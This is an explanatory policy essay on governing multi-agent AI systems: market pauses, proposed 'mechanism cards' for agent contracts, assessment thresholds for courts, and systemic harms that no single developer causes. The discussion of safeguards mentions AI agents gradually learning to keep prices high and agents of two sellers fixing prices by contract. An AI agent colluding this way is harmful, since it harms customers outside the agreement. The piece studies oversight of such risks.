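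An alternative is to use automatic pauses, as in financial markets, one of the fields the memo draws on. American stock exchanges normally pause all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% below its previous close, without first working out which trader caused the fall. A marketplace for AI agents could likewise stop automated purchases if prices doubled within an hour. That would limit a sudden surge, but it would miss a slow change, such as agents gradually learning to keep prices high.

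The Australian Government's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) also includes tiers of governance for groups of agents. Under such tiers, a company that runs three agents in its own warehouse could be exempt from the checks needed for thousands of agents that trade with strangers.

### A card for a cooperation mechanism

Regulators and marketplaces also need to know whether the rules that agents operate under are safe. Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card", modelled on the cards that developers publish for AI models. It would describe the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal model and guarantees, and the version tested, and report how well that version worked and what safety failures the testers saw. Here is what a card for contracts might contain, based on the *CoopEval* experiments.

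| Item | Contracts between AI agents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure needed | A record of what each agent did, a way to transfer payments, and someone to collect them from a cheat's owner |
| Formal model and guarantees | Agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. In theory, selfish agents can then sustain any outcome they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium |
| Version tested | Agents draft contracts and vote for one. The test used six models in four games with two or three players |
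| Performance | 0.801 on a scale where 0 is mutual defection and 1 is full cooperation, compared with 0.072 without a mechanism |
| Safety failures observed | Unequal gains, with one model scoring 1.138 and another 0.450 |

The card would help a marketplace see that its conditions differ from those in the test. The experiments enforced every contract automatically, so a marketplace that can't trace agents' owners should expect a lower score. Tewolde says there may be no single best mechanism, since designers control different things in different settings.

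A card that lists only the failures testers happened to see could give false reassurance. A separate entry for effects on people outside the agreement, such as the customers of two sellers who fix prices by contract, would help. Marking that entry "not tested" where that was true would make the omission hard to overlook.

### What is a healthy institution?

People who agree that courts should be fair and quick may still disagree about how much fairness to give up for speed. Suppose AI cuts a court's average waiting time from 12 months to 6, while the share of rulings overturned on appeal rises from 4% to 6%. No measurement can determine whether the court is healthier. Weidinger and colleagues accept that every evaluation involves value judgements, starting with the choice of what to measure.

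But a parliament could set a standard for assessment without fully defining a healthy court. For example, it could decide in advance that no more than 5% of rulings may be overturned, and a system that exceeded that limit would fail, however fast it was. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such limits are legitimate only if they are set through a suitable process, such as one run by an expert group or a democratic body, or a fair deliberation that includes the people affected. A developer that sets its own limit has an interest in choosing one it can meet.

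The system also has to be compared with realistic alternatives. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a checklist for assessing whether a system does better than current practice and simpler options without AI, and how its effects differ between groups and change over time. If hiring two more clerks would shorten the court's queue without increasing errors, the case for the AI system would be much weaker.

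Assessors need to examine the institution as well as the software. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments in the Global South, reports that the most important problems often lay outside the model. Some institutions had neither the staff nor the authority to act on the system's output. A test of the model alone would not have shown how it would work in those institutions.

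### Harm that no single company causes

A developer can assess its own product honestly and still miss the product's effect in combination with others. Suppose a court can handle 1,000 cases a month and receives 800. Five companies each release a legal assistant that leads people to file 60 more cases a month. Each company calculates that its product will raise the total to 860, well within the court's capacity. Together, the five products raise it to 1,100, and the backlog grows by 100 cases every month.

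None of the five could have predicted this without knowing its competitors' plans. Weidinger and colleagues therefore give the main responsibility for assessing systemic impact to governments and other outsiders, who can follow a whole sector for years and often have access to public data. Developers would remain mainly responsible for assessing capability, and the companies that turn models into products would remain mainly responsible for assessing human interaction.

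This division of work makes sense, but outsiders often lack the evidence they need. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that evaluations depend on privileged information such as logs and model access. The court can count its cases but may not know which ones an assistant drafted. A regulator could require each company to report how many its assistant drafted, and add up the figures. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and lawmakers could require similar access to AI companies' data.

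Developers could also do more. Each of the five could consider, without needing secret information, what would happen if every competitor released a similar assistant. Participants at a 2024 retreat told the Cooperative AI Foundation that evaluations rarely considered interactions between AI systems (*Cooperative AI and Governance*, 2024). Companies whose agents deal with each other directly could test them together in a sandbox. Joint tests would miss agents that join the market later, so monitoring would have to continue after release.

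### Will assessment become paperwork?

Companies that must pass a test have reason to improve their score in the easiest way. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes how benchmarks stop measuring what they should once developers treat them as targets. In its simulation of the AI market, keeping the test questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The result is a hypothesis to test in the real market, but it gives some reason to doubt that secrecy alone will be enough.

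A written assessment can even more easily become a formality, because a company can describe a risk at length and then declare it acceptable. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising gaps in reporting could lead to superficial compliance, and that extra requirements could burden small developers most. But one developer they interviewed said that companies often run evaluations only if it helps the business or regulation forces them to. Without a legal duty, many companies might assess nothing.

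Independent checks could make the duty harder to evade. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, and three stood out: incident reporting, risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders before release. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether the measures have worked. Medicine and aviation have long combined compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports, but they can count deaths and crashes, while failures caused by AI in courts would be less obvious to an auditor.

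The response to a bad result probably matters more than the length of the report. Weidinger and colleagues say that organisations must be able to delay a release or suspend a system already in use. Before adopting an AI system, a court could commit to returning to its old procedure if more than 5% of rulings are overturned in the first year. To make that possible, it would have to keep training people to do the work without AI.
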